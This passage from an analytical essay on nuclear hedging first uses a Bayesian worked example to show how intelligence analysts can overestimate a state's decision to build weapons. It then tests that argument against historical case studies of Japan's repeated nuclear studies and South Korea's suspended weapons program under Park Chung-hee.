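| Purely civilian | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 15% |
| Undecided hedger | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 65% |
| Decided to build | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 20% |

Suppose another analyst sees the same signs but considers only a civilian program and a decision to build, with the same starting odds of 70 to 5. This analyst compares 0.035 with 0.045 and concludes that there is a 56 percent chance the state has decided to build. The analyst goes wrong by leaving out the most likely explanation, though the evidence and arithmetic are sound.

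More evidence of the same kind does little to correct this. The signs are 18 times as likely in a state that has decided as in a civilian one, but only 1.5 times as likely as in an undecided hedger. If the first analyst observes a second, independent group of signs with the same probabilities, the chance of a civilian program drops to about 1 percent. The chance that the state has decided rises only to 31 percent, while the chance that it is undecided is 68 percent. These two chances would become about equal only after four such groups in total.

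Real indicators are also seldom independent. An analyst who has already counted an oversized enrichment plant learns almost nothing from the surplus uranium it produces. A government that fears an air strike on the plant may bury it and keep quiet about where the spare centrifuges are. That secrecy becomes another warning sign, but it adds no information about whether the government has decided to build a weapon. A long list of warning signs can therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears.

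Statements have the same weakness. In 1974 the Shah of Iran reportedly boasted that his country would have nuclear weapons "without any doubt". Some in the Western press took this as a sign of determination to build them. Fuhrmann reads it as a warning to other countries in the region not to get their own, and the US ambassador in Tehran interpreted it that way at the time.

To distinguish a state that has decided to build weapons from an undecided hedger, an analyst needs a sign that hedgers rarely produce. Suppose that the manufacture of bomb components comes to light in half of the states that have decided, in 5 percent of undecided hedgers and in no civilian programs. Combined with the original signs, this discovery would raise the probability that the state has decided from 20 to 75 percent. Failing to find such manufacture would be weaker evidence against a decision, since half of the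 states that had decided would have kept it hidden.

Levite and Dalton propose interpreting ambiguous signs in context. Analysts would ask whether an activity's scale and timing fit its stated purpose, whether separate activities together form a known path to a weapon, and whether the program has the safety, security and liability arrangements of an ordinary civilian industry. Most of these questions help distinguish civilian programs from the rest. Activities that together form a path to a weapon might indicate a state in a hurry, but a hedger who wants a credible option needs them to fit together too. The method is probably more useful for estimating what a state still lacks, and so how much time other governments have.

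A state that has not decided to build a bomb may still have a hidden aim, which is to keep the option open. Leaders can intend this and conceal it, and spies can discover it, as the Taiwanese documents show. The argument therefore applies only to a hidden intention to build, which may not exist. In the worked example, the signs leave an 85 percent chance that the state is either hedging or building. An agency can correctly report this as the chance of a hidden aim, but it would be wrong to report it as the chance of a bomb program. Levite and Dalton warn that even a well-established aim of reaching the threshold may conceal a more distant goal.

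A finding that a state is undecided is not reassuring either. Suppose an undecided state has a 10 percent chance of deciding to build in any given year, no state reverses its decision and no new evidence arrives. The probability that the state in the example has decided to build would rise from 20 percent to 46 percent after five years and exceed 50 percent after six. Even an accurate report that a threshold state's leaders have not decided is a reason to keep watching, because it may be out of date within a year.

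### Premise 4: how many hedgers had decided

These results all depend on the starting probabilities, which have to come from history. If the analyst initially gives "undecided" and "decided" a 15 percent chance each, the same signs raise the chance that the state has decided to build to 52 percent, and the chance that it is undecided to only 35 percent. The argument would then be much weaker, although an analyst who ignored hedging would still be overconfident, putting the chance of a decision to build at 79 percent.

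Levite's argument that intelligence estimates exaggerated weapons intent is the most direct support for premise 4. He uses it to explain why so few of the states widely believed to be seeking nuclear weapons ever acquired them. Later scholars carried the mistake into research by relying on the same estimates to build theories of why states want the bomb. In an earlier article on nuclear reversal, Levite had offered hedging as an alternative explanation for the behavior of many of these states. He was a senior official at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission from 2002 to 2007, and an official from a country so worried about its neighbors' programs might have been expected to favor the higher estimates.

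Forecasts from the period were too high. Squassoni (2021), in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, recalls that President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as twenty-five more states might get nuclear weapons within a decade. The Defense Department predicted eight. Only nine states have them today. This is weak evidence for Levite's view because most observers attribute much of the difference to the NPT, which came later. A state that wanted a bomb in 1963 but gave up under pressure in 1970 would have made the forecast wrong even though the state was never undecided.

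Datasets of nuclear programs provide better evidence. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, finds that thirty-one countries at least explored a weapons program, seventeen launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Fourteen countries, nearly half, explored the idea and went no further. That is consistent with many states being hedgers, but some of the fourteen may have briefly considered the bomb and rejected it. The seven that launched programs without acquiring weapons are just as ambiguous, because they may have decided to build weapons and then changed their minds, or started a program to have the option.

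Even the number of weapons programs is uncertain. Another published summary of Bleek's paper gives sixteen instead of seventeen, and the paper itself lists plausible alternative codings and disagreements with other scholars. Whitlark and Mehta count thirty-two states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Ten of those got nuclear weapons and seventeen others had weapons programs at some point, which makes twenty-seven states with programs, ten more than Bleek's figure. The twenty-seven presumably include states that Bleek would say had only explored. Whitlark and Mehta describe the other five, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain, as having had only energy-related programs, but Fuhrmann names Spain as a country that embraced hedging.

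Disputes like these arise because researchers have to decide how much activity counts as a program. In the codebook for their dataset, Jo and Gartzke record Egypt as having had no weapons program because its ambitions in the late 1950s and 1960s never turned into an actual one. They exclude Australia because its part in British weapons work was not an independent project. They also warn that clear information about undeclared programs is scarce because they often have to be secret.

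Sonali Singh and Christopher Way sort states into four categories: not interested, exploring, pursuing and acquiring. None is reserved for a state that deliberately keeps the option of building a bomb but goes no further. Researchers have to record such a state as exploring or pursuing, although it may not be moving toward a bomb at all. The categories can also shape later predictions. When researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a model of states' propensity to seek weapons, they treated Singh and Way's categories as the "truth" that the model had to match. Such a model may reproduce the judgments behind those classifications very well and still be unable to show whether any leader had decided to build a bomb.

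The datasets therefore support a weaker version of premise 4. Many states explored or pursued nuclear weapons without acquiring them, and activity alone was a poor predictor of which ones would succeed. Archival research is needed to establish how many of the leaders were undecided at any given time, because this cannot be determined from the counts.

Some states that might have seemed undecided had already decided to build weapons. After the United States and the Soviet Union discovered the Kalahari test site, they pressed South Africa to stop its weapons work. An analyst who took the lack of a test as a sign of indecision would have been badly wrong. Fuhrmann also counts Iraq's program under Saddam Hussein in the 1980s among those whose leaders had firmly decided to arm. These cases are a good reason never to set the probability of a secret decision near zero, but they do not show that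 secret deciders outnumber undecided hedgers. Researchers may hear of secret deciders more often because a finished bomb or a defeated regime leaves clearer records than indecision does.

A more awkward objection is that no evidence could ever refute the claim that a state is undecided, because an analyst can interpret nuclear work as keeping the option open and a halt as waiting. But an authoritative order to build would refute the claim, and large-scale production of bomb components would come close. If the claim is true, a source with good access to the leadership will find studies, budgets and arguments but no order. Analysts who assume a hidden plan by default also make their view impossible to refute if they take every failure to find the plan as proof of skillful concealment. Both kinds of analyst can guard against this by writing down in advance what evidence would change their minds.

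How much outsiders can learn about a state's intentions is in dispute. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can rarely be confident about one another's intentions, because leaders keep them private and can change them. Whitlark and Mehta similarly say that outsiders may find it impossible to be certain about the intentions of latent states. In a 2026 study of nuclear threats, Perkovich attributes the difficulty to governments that are deliberately ambiguous in what they say and do. On these views, an agency should expect to be uncertain about a hedger whether or not the hedger's leaders have decided, and should not treat its own uncertainty as evidence that they are undecided.

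Keren Yarhi-Milo found in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) that political leaders rely heavily on vivid information, such as their personal impressions of foreign counterparts, while intelligence organizations concentrate on the military capabilities they are set up to track. If nuclear analysts behave the same way, they will focus mainly on plants, stockpiles and missiles, where an undecided hedger and a state that has decided look most alike.

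## Japan: repeated studies and no order to build

Between 1964 and 1995, Japanese officials and their advisers studied at least five times whether the country should have nuclear weapons, and they reportedly did so again in 2006. Nobody has found an order to build any. Historians can read several of the studies and some of what prime ministers said in private, so they can look for a weapons decision directly instead of inferring one from plants and stockpiles.

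### Sato's change of course

China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, and Eisaku Sato became Japan's prime minister less than a month later. Samuels and Schoff write in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* that he initially supported Japanese nuclear weapons. But in January 1965 he assured President Lyndon Johnson that Japan would not build any, and Johnson promised to defend Japan with American ones if necessary. Sato also asked the US defense secretary to pledge nuclear weapons against China if war broke out. According to Dawn's *Japan asked US to be ready for N-strike on China*, he offered to let the United States move such weapons through Japanese waters, though not Japanese territory.

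It is unclear whether Sato ever wanted a Japanese bomb. Samuels and Schoff note that some scholars suspect he argued for one to extract the American guarantee, while others are less certain. If he did want one, it was a wish he dropped when the United States objected and his own government's studies favored American protection.

In December 1967 Sato told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the country would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction. The Diet adopted these three non-nuclear principles by resolution in 1971 but never made them law. Sato privately called the principles "nonsense". He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974.

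Sato's "nonsense" remark may have expressed irritation at the third principle's ban on hosting American nuclear weapons, and had nothing to do with building Japanese ones. The ban got in the way of the American protection he wanted. In November 1969 he and President Richard Nixon concluded a secret *Agreed Minute to Joint Communique* (1969), which provided for American nuclear weapons to return to Okinawa in a "great emergency". A foreign agency that overheard the remark might have taken it as proof of a hidden bomb program.

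### What the Cabinet's researchers advised

The Cabinet Research Office was an intelligence agency attached directly to the Cabinet. *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration* (Toshimitsu Kishi, 2018) lists seventeen reports on nuclear policy that the office commissioned between 1963 and 1970. Kishi relies partly on interviews with Minro Shigaki, who ran the project.

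Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, wrote one of the first studies six weeks after the Chinese test. He saw the logic of a Japanese bomb but thought the country could not afford a force able to survive an attack by China or the Soviet Union. He advised against making nuclear armament a national policy, but wrote that Japan should keep a latent ability to build weapons in case arming became unavoidable. Japan should demonstrate that ability, he argued, through civilian nuclear energy and by launching satellites on home-built rockets. Wakaizumi was recommending an option plan, though as an outside scholar he could not adopt one for the state.

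The best-known study came from a nuclear chemist, Hidetake Kakihana, a journalist, Hisashi Maeda, and two political scientists, Yonosuke Nagai and Michio Royama. They met about sixteen times from January 1968. In the first part, finished that September, they asked what a Japanese nuclear force would take:

- **Material:** Japan could not enrich uranium, so it would need plutonium. Its reactors at Tokai might produce about 100 kilograms a year, but under IAEA inspection, and Japan had no plant to separate it.
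- **Time:** A bomb would take about six years and at least four tests. A missile guidance system would probably take at least eight years.
- **Money:** A modest force would cost an average of 61.2 billion yen a year for ten years, and a small high-performance one 201.6 billion.

They concluded that making a few plutonium bombs would be relatively easy but building a useful force would be very hard. In the second part, which Royama mainly wrote and they completed in January 1970, they considered whether Japan should try.

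The second part advised against weapons on strategic grounds. About half of Japan's population lived in one urban belt along the Pacific coast, so the country could not withstand even a single hydrogen bomb. The group also considered France, which had built its own nuclear force because it doubted American protection, and found Japan's position less favorable. Japan faced two nuclear enemies, while France faced only one, and it had no diplomatic relations with one of the two. France's force did not frighten its allies, but a Japanese force would arouse suspicion in Washington as well as in Moscow and Beijing.

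Sources disagree on whether this was a secret study by Japan's leader. Kuramitsu (2026) writes in *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles* that Sato secretly explored the nuclear option from 1968 to 1970. Shigaki told Toshimitsu Kishi that the office chose its topics without input from the Prime Minister's Office, although it sent Sato the result. The study also did not stay secret for long. Royama published the second part in a book in March 1970, and the office printed a version in its own journal in May. Toshimitsu Kishi concludes that officials wanted to win the public over to a non-nuclear policy. Royama remembered that the office had held the work back because nobody could predict its conclusion.

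Both accounts could be partly right. The foreword assumed that Japan would remain a non-nuclear state, which fits a government explaining its policy. Royama's recollection suggests that someone in the office still considered the question open. Either way, the study records deliberation by people who had no authority to decide. It is also a poor plan for a bomb, because the Japanese group considered plutonium from an inspected reactor, which Japan could have used only by breaking its agreements. American officials who studied the same problem in the mid-1960s assumed that Japan would build a heavy-water reactor and run it on uranium free of inspection. People with orders to prepare a weapon would probably have looked for that easier route.

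### A ministry paper on keeping the potential

The strongest evidence that Japanese officials planned to keep a nuclear option is a top-secret paper that senior Foreign Ministry officials drafted in 1969. It ran to about a hundred pages and covered the prerequisites of Japan's foreign policy. In the translation that Samuels and Schoff quote, the officials wrote that Japan would "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons" whether or not it joined the NPT, and would let nobody interfere.

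The newspaper Mainichi Shimbun disclosed the paper in 1994. Former officials who had helped draft it said they were trying to build an unspoken consensus inside the government, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Decision To Ensure Nuclear-Arms Potential Revealed*. Mainichi also reported that the ministry believed Japan already had nuclear-arms potential and saw it as strong diplomatic leverage.

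The paper therefore shows a plan to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, and the plan explicitly stopped short of producing them. It is less clear that the plan was the Japanese state's, because officials were still trying to build a consensus and no published account shows the Cabinet adopting the paper. If the potential already existed, carrying out the plan only required Japan to continue with civilian nuclear power and resist foreign demands to limit it.

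Japanese officials gave other governments different impressions in 1969. The head of the Japanese delegation to talks with West Germany said Japan could make nuclear weapons if a threat arose on the Korean Peninsula. This account comes from West German documents that Japan's Foreign Ministry later cited, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan discussed with W. Germany in 1969 possibility of going nuclear*. In September, Foreign Minister Kiichi Aichi told the Soviet premier that Japan was capable of arming itself but had resolved not to, The Japan Times' *Japan opted out of nukes in '69* (2007) reports. An agency that intercepted only the first conversation might have reported a conditional intention to build. Without evidence that anyone had prepared to act if the threat arose, the remark looks more like a prediction or an attempt to find out what the Germans thought.

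### The later reviews

Yasuhiro Nakasone, who became head of the Defense Agency in 1970 and later prime minister, ordered another study that year. CBS News' *Japan Considered Nuke Arsenal* reports that his experts estimated Japan could have nuclear weapons in five years for 200 billion yen, but called the project unfeasible because the country had nowhere to test them. In his memoirs, Nakasone said he had always opposed a Japanese bomb. But The Japan Times quotes him as saying that if the United States withdrew its protection, Japan would "have to consider various options", including possession. He was keeping an option open rather than stating a conditional intention, since he left the choice undecided even if that protection ended.

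Researchers at the National Defense College reached a similar technical conclusion in 1981. They found that Japan could make simple atomic bombs but would need full American support to develop the means of delivering them (*Nuclear arsenal deemed infeasible in '81*, The Japan Times, 2004).

Three defense officials took up the question again after the Cold War, amid worry about North Korea, in the Japan Defense Agency's *Concerning the Problem of the Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). They asked which conditions might make nuclear weapons necessary and how Japan could explain a nuclear option to the world. They saw no merit in a nuclear option because neighbors would lose trust in Japan and because the American alliance, which rests on US nuclear protection, would lose credibility, according to The Japan Times' *Defense Agency concluded in '95 that nuclear arms aren't worth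 it* (2003).

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Japan Is Not an Obstacle to a US "No-First-Use" Policy* (2021) cites two such government inquiries to argue that there is no appreciable risk of Japan building nuclear weapons in response to a change in US nuclear policy. This puts too much weight on the inquiries. American protection was a large part of the case against weapons in 1995, so the conclusion does not necessarily hold if that protection is gone.

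The newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported on a 2006 study in which government experts estimated that a prototype warhead would take three to five years and cost 200 to 300 billion yen, without saying whether Japan should build it. The government denied that any such document existed (Arms Control Wonk, 2006). If the study exists, it is a feasibility study and does not show that Japan wanted a weapon or had decided to build one. Nor does it show that Japan had kept itself ready to build one. *The Sankei Article on Japanese Nukes* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) reproduces a summary in which the experts thought that Japan could not realistically expand its enrichment plant to make weapons material, and that spent fuel from its ordinary power reactors would be unsuitable. They thought the quickest route was a new kind of reactor.

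### Plutonium and the view from Washington

Japan held about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, most of it in Britain and France. It began building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993, but the plant had still not opened in 2025, after more than two dozen postponements.

Outsiders cite this plutonium stock more than any other sign of Japanese intentions. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per weapon, it would be enough for more than 5,000 bombs. Kitamura (1996) had already asked in *Japan's Plutonium Program* whether the program was a proliferation threat, since Japan was the only state without nuclear weapons that operated both enrichment and reprocessing plants.

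The surplus is real, but it is weak evidence about whether Japan has decided to build a weapon. Sankei's experts thought plutonium from ordinary power reactors was unusable in weapons, although the IAEA makes no such exception in its figure. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably build a weapon within months, but Sankei reported three to five years, so it is not even certain that Japan is a threshold state. The stock has also been large for decades, under many prime ministers, and its size need not have changed if one of them had secretly ordered a bomb.

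American analysts studied Japan's nuclear policy as well as its plants. US intelligence produced a report, *The Outlook for Nuclear Weapons Production in Japan*, in 1957, when Nobusuke Kishi was prime minister. His government considered nuclear weapons a viable idea, but the public largely opposed them. In April 1967 the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research reported on articles by Kiichi Saeki, a former head of the National Defense College. The analysts described a policy of reserving the right to produce nuclear weapons while staying close to the United States and continuing civilian research.

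That was a good reading of the evidence. Saeki had briefed Sato only a month earlier, and the report that he and a colleague apparently handed over warned that an independent Japanese bomb could undermine the alliance. The analysts learned of an influential case for keeping the option open by reading a well-connected adviser's published work, and they didn't need to assume there was a secret plan behind it.

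### Why no order came

Samuels and Schoff think Japan hedged on purpose. In their account, its leaders decided early to do without nuclear weapons, relied on American protection and kept the foundations of a program in case that protection failed. They cite the 1969 paper and Nobusuke Kishi's 1957 instruction to government lawyers to declare nuclear weapons for self-defense constitutional. They also point out that Japan has kept a costly fuel cycle, which includes a kind of reactor most countries have abandoned. Whenever the region became more dangerous, Japanese officials reexamined the nuclear option, let Washington notice and accepted new assurances.

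This account explains the timing of the studies well, and suggests that some of them were useful to Japan mainly because Americans might hear of them. It is weaker where it treats decades of cabinets as following one strategy. Hughes (2007), in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)*, finds that Japan never carried out hedging as a coherent national strategy, although its leaders kept legal obstacles to a bomb low. He therefore regards the outcome of any future debate as uncertain.

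Jacques Hymans (2011), in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation*, looks instead at who could stop a decision. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Japanese nuclear policy has accumulated many of them, including ministries, regulators, electricity companies and the governors of prefectures with nuclear plants. A prime minister who wanted a bomb would have to win over or defeat many of them. The 1968 group anticipated part of this problem, warning that the government would struggle to get even the necessary engineers to agree.

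The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Japan is hedging deliberately, a collapse of the American guarantee should produce a serious move toward weapons. If Hymans is right, it might produce years of argument and no decision. But while his account of Japan's institutions can explain why an attempt to build weapons would fail, it doesn't explain why the records contain no attempt by a prime minister.

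The remaining explanation is that Japan built its nuclear industry for energy. Japan has almost no fossil fuels of its own, and NTI's *Sixty Years After Nuclear Devastation* lists worries about energy supply among the reasons it signed the NPT only in 1970 and ratified it only in 1976. NTI also mentions a limited internal debate about whether Japan might someday want weapons. The 1968 group wanted Japan to enrich uranium so that its power stations would not depend on American fuel. Delays in building the first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, also do not suggest a government in a hurry to obtain plutonium.

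Energy policy can explain the plants, but not why diplomats wrote in secret that Japan should keep the potential to make bombs. The competing explanations are more compatible than the disputes over them suggest. Engineers and electricity companies built the capacity for civilian reasons, some officials saw its military value and chose to protect it, and any further step was difficult because so many people would have to agree. On this account, Japan is a hedger because of what its officials wrote in 1969, though it would hold much the same plutonium if they had never written it.

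Japan meets the definition of an undecided hedger because no leader is known to have decided to build nuclear weapons. The word "undecided" can mislead, though, because most of Japan's studies recommended against weapons and its governments have repeatedly accepted that advice. They decided against a bomb for the time being while keeping the means to build one later.

### Hosting American weapons or building Japanese ones

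The debate reopened on November 11, 2025, when a Diet member asked Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi whether the government's revised security documents would keep the three principles. She said her government maintained them as a policy guideline "at this stage", but she would not commit to the wording. Ryall (2025), in *Japan debates nuclear policy amid China, N. Korea threats*, reported that the ruling party would discuss scrapping all three, and raised the prospect of an independent Japanese deterrent.

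Takaichi's own objection was narrower. In her 2024 book, quoted by Kuramitsu, she wrote that refusing to let nuclear weapons into the country was "not realistic" if Japan expected the United States to protect it with them. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for submarines that may call at Japanese ports. In 1960 Japan's government secretly agreed that American ships could carry nuclear weapons through Japan without consultation. In 2010 Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada said that in an emergency the government of the day would have to decide whether to allow a temporary port call.

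In 2026 the argument was mostly about this third principle. In June the junior coalition party proposed a "realistic review" of it. The Prime Minister's Office had urged the party to "go a step further", according to a Mainichi report cited in Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026). On August 6, in Hiroshima, Takaichi declined to rule out a revision. Three days later, in Nagasaki, she said the policy "remains unchanged" and Japan would uphold its NPT obligations, as the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Prime Minister Takaichi Spoke to the Press* records. Ota, in *Conceptual Twist of Japanese Nuclear Policy*, describes Japanese nuclear policy as a play for two audiences, the United States and antinuclear opinion at home, and Takaichi's answers gave something to each.

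*Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (Jiji Press, 2026) cited sources saying that by November the government was leaning toward keeping all three principles and adding an emergency exception based on Okada's remarks. The new documents had not appeared by December 6. According to Japanese reports relayed by China's state broadcaster CCTV (2026), the government aimed to finish them on December 18, and its expert panel was expected to favor keeping the principles. On December 6 the ruling party's policy chief said an exception was still possible.

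The public evidence about a Japanese bomb is much thinner. In December 2025 a senior government official said that Japan "should possess nuclear weapons" (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Refrains from Denying Revision of Nonnuclear Principles*, 2026). The remark expresses one official's wish, and Takaichi's government has announced no plan to act on it. Kuramitsu sees no prospect of Japan building weapons now that it has ratified the NPT. That claim is too strong, because a state can leave the treaty. Cost may be a better reason to doubt that Japan will build them. Nishida (2025) argues that a credible deterrent would need several kinds of forces that are hard to destroy, that Japan would have to fund them on top of a rising defense budget, and that this would take far longer than making the bombs.

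An exception for American ships might make a Japanese bomb less likely, so an analyst could be wrong to count it as a step toward one. Kuramitsu suggests that a review of the third principle could strengthen American deterrence in the region and so weaken Japan's incentive to seek its own weapons.

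## South Korea: a suspended weapons effort and later laboratory experiments

South Korea is a harder case for the argument than Japan because its president, Park Chung-hee, paid scientists to design a nuclear warhead. Park, a general who took power in 1961, secretly authorized the work and tried to buy a plant that could supply the plutonium. He suspended the effort in December 1976 under American pressure. Historians still disagree about whether he had decided to build a bomb.

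### Park's steps toward a weapon

In 1968 North Korean commandos raided Park's residence, and he thought the American response was weak. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided, over his strong objections, to withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. Nixon then approached China without consulting him. Jang (2016) argues in *The Evolution of US Extended Deterrence and South Korea’s Nuclear Ambitions* that Park's growing doubts about American protection led him to decide in the early 1970s to develop nuclear weapons, even though the United States still had its own in South Korea.

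A secret government weapons committee reportedly voted for nuclear weapons around this time. In 1972 Park's aide Oh Won-chul gave him a paper recommending plutonium bombs. Oh described the paper in later interviews, and the colleague who drafted it confirmed his account, according to the Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History*. Also in 1972, one physicist and one explosives technician began working on a warhead at the Agency for Defense Development, the military's research arm.

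Much of what is known about the next stage comes from a June 1978 CIA study, which Hayes and Moon (2011) examine in detail in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Park authorized a proper warhead design effort in December 1974, as part of a program called Project 890. About fifty people were working on warheads by mid-1975, and more than 250 were working on missiles a year later. The missile engineers were modifying an American air-defense missile to hit ground targets up to 350 kilometers away. The warhead group quarreled, lacked skills and apparently made little progress.

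South Korea also needed plutonium. Its officials began talks with France in 1972 and signed a contract for a reprocessing plant in April 1975. That month South Korea also ratified the NPT, largely because Canada had made this a condition of selling it a power reactor. The South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the French plant was too small to produce weapons material. When American officials replied that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs, the ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

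### How American officials read the signs

*The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017) collects the American records. In July 1974 the US embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defense planners wanted to be able to produce nuclear weapons eventually. Its evidence was little more than the planners' growing independence and their doubts about American commitments. Staff at the US mission to the IAEA shared the concern and wrote of "ROK-type fence straddlers" (ROK stands for Republic of Korea), which is close to a description of an undecided hedger.

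The embassy gathered more information over the following months and reported a "strong presumption" that the government had decided to begin "the initial phases of a nuclear weapons development program". This judgment was correct, and the embassy did not go beyond the evidence by reporting a decision to build.

Officials were less careful in other reports. In November 1974 they told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Park had informed Korean journalists of an order to build atomic bombs by 1977. In a joint study completed in January 1975, the Director of Central Intelligence's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975), several US agencies doubted that South Korea could produce a nuclear device in less than ten years. When the State Department relayed this finding to its embassy, it wrote that South Korea could have nuclear weapons *within* ten years. The study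 dealt mainly with capability and noted that much of the equipment for a large weapons program would also help to generate electricity.

*Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* warned Kissinger that if South Korea began building a reprocessing plant, others would widely assume it was working on a bomb. The plant would therefore destabilize the region whatever Park intended.

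### Pressure and suspension

From August 1975 the American ambassador pressed South Korea to cancel the French contract. South Korean officials said they wanted the plant for training and research, and complained that Japan was buying a much larger one. The Americans threatened to withhold a loan for a power reactor. Kissinger's advisers saw an "element of bluff" in South Korea's refusals and recommended keeping up the pressure.

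South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), it assured Canada in writing that it was not pursuing reprocessing, and the Canadian reactor sale went ahead the next day. Citing newly released foreign ministry files, Yoon reported in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (2008) that Park dropped his weapons plan at this point. But the CIA found that Project 890 continued until December. The ministry's files may record only the end of the work that diplomats handled.

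American pressure was only one reason for the suspension. The CIA also cited the weapons agency's poor performance and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb. Hayes and Moon give most weight to renewed American protection, including a large show of force in August 1976 after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border.

### To build, to prepare or to bargain

Good evidence supports Jang's view that Park decided to develop nuclear weapons. Park had scientists designing a warhead and a missile together, and CIA analysts thought the attention to missiles implied an interest in having several weapons. Some of his staff expected the United States to tolerate a South Korean bomb eventually, as they believed it was tolerating Israel's. If Park did order bombs by 1977, he had made a weapons decision.

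In 1978 the CIA concluded that Park had not decided to build nuclear weapons. Its analysts judged that in late 1974 he chose only to acquire the capacity to build them, as a "precautionary measure carrying a tolerable level of risk". They noted that he had acted on a vague briefing, that nobody had written a study of the arguments for and against nuclear weapons, and that the government had not worked out who would control them. These facts show poor planning, but they do not rule out a decision to build the weapons.

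Events after the suspension are better evidence for the CIA's conclusion. The warhead designers moved to work on conventional explosives, and the missile engineers resumed their project in September 1977. Researchers wanted to do more but had little success getting permission. According to the CIA, the leadership tolerated the remaining work because it kept the option open "without translating into any kind of commitment to nuclear weapons".

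Other historians think Park was bargaining. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, argue that his government used the French contract to extract security guarantees and other benefits from Washington, and that it had signaled its willingness to stop before it officially did so. In June 1975 Park told The Washington Post that if the American nuclear umbrella were removed, "we have to start developing our nuclear capability to save ourselves". Taken literally, this was misleading because his warhead team had already been working for months, but it may have been an honest account of the condition under which he would build a weapon.

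Bargaining explains Park's behavior in 1975 better than it explains how the program began. He hid the program from the Americans until they discovered it in late 1974, so he could not use it as leverage before then. Choi and Lee describe South Korean officials trying to reassure France as late as December 1975 so that the project could go ahead, which suggests they wanted the plant as well as whatever they could get for giving it up. Hayes and Moon suggest that Park came to value the program more as a way to influence American policy.

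The available evidence shows that Park approved warhead design, missile development and an attempt to buy a reprocessing plant, but nobody has produced an order to manufacture weapons. The reported order to build them by 1977 is secondhand, and the date was unrealistic for a country that had no way to separate plutonium. Park may not have known how unrealistic it was, because the weapons agency exaggerated what it could do in order to get a larger budget. On balance, the best-supported reading is that Park decided to prepare.

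The record of the program is uncertain. Oh said that Park kept the confidential documents on Project 890 in his personal safe, and that a new military government received them after Park's assassination in 1979. Oh later searched the National Archives for them but could not find them. Hayes and Moon also warn that the CIA may have misunderstood who ran the program. CIA analysts counted Oh among the officials who came to oppose it, while other accounts describe him as one of its leaders.

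If the CIA was right, the case supports the undecided hedger argument even where there is strong evidence of weapons work. A team of fifty warhead designers is about as strong an indicator as a foreign agency could hope to find, short of weapons production, and analysts who knew about this team still concluded that Park had not decided to build. But the case also counts against using the argument to dismiss suspicion, because the American officials who suspected secret weapons work were right. Park's indecision would also have offered little reassurance if France had delivered the plant, since he made the 1974 decision alone and faced none of the veto players who could stop a Japanese prime minister.

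The 1978 study is a good model for reporting on a state like this. The analysts listed what they had looked for and not found:

- current work on warhead design
- attempts to acquire uranium enrichment
- current efforts to acquire reprocessing
- stockpiles of fissile material
- work on making weapons

They then described the choices South Korea would face by 1980 and what would influence them, above all its confidence in American protection and the threat from North Korea. They treated the future decision as a mystery in Treverton's sense. They also noticed that South Korea had bought lasers that might be the start of a small enrichment program.

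### The experiments disclosed in 2004

In August 2004 the South Korean government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. Inspectors found that this was one of several undeclared activities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) gives these details:

| Date | Activity | Result |
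|---|---|---|
| 1979–1981 | Chemical enrichment, to test whether it could make 3 percent fuel | A very small amount at 0.72 percent |
| 1980s | Production of natural uranium metal | About 154 kg |
| 1982 | Separation of plutonium from uranium irradiated in a research reactor | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the irradiated uranium, about 98 percent plutonium-239 |
| 2000 | Laser enrichment | 200 mg at an average of 10.2 percent, with a peak of 77 percent |

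An analyst who knew only that enrichment had peaked at 77 percent would probably have concluded that South Korea was working on a bomb. That level is far above that of reactor fuel, and Dawn based its headline, *South Korea made near bomb-grade uranium*, on it. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argued that enrichment to such a level "could only represent an interest in nuclear weapons".

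The quantities suggest a different conclusion. By the IAEA's benchmarks, a weapon requires 125,000 times as much uranium as the scientists enriched and more than 11,000 times as much plutonium as the irradiated uranium contained. Most of the uranium they enriched was not highly enriched. People testing a separation method may want to know how well it can separate, and a high reading in a trace of material helps show this.

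However, the small quantities do not prove that the work was innocent. A government that wanted to keep a weapons option would need to know whether lasers could enrich uranium, and it could find out with a few milligrams. The experiments are consistent with scientific curiosity, fuel research or hedging, and they are very weak evidence of a decision to build weapons.

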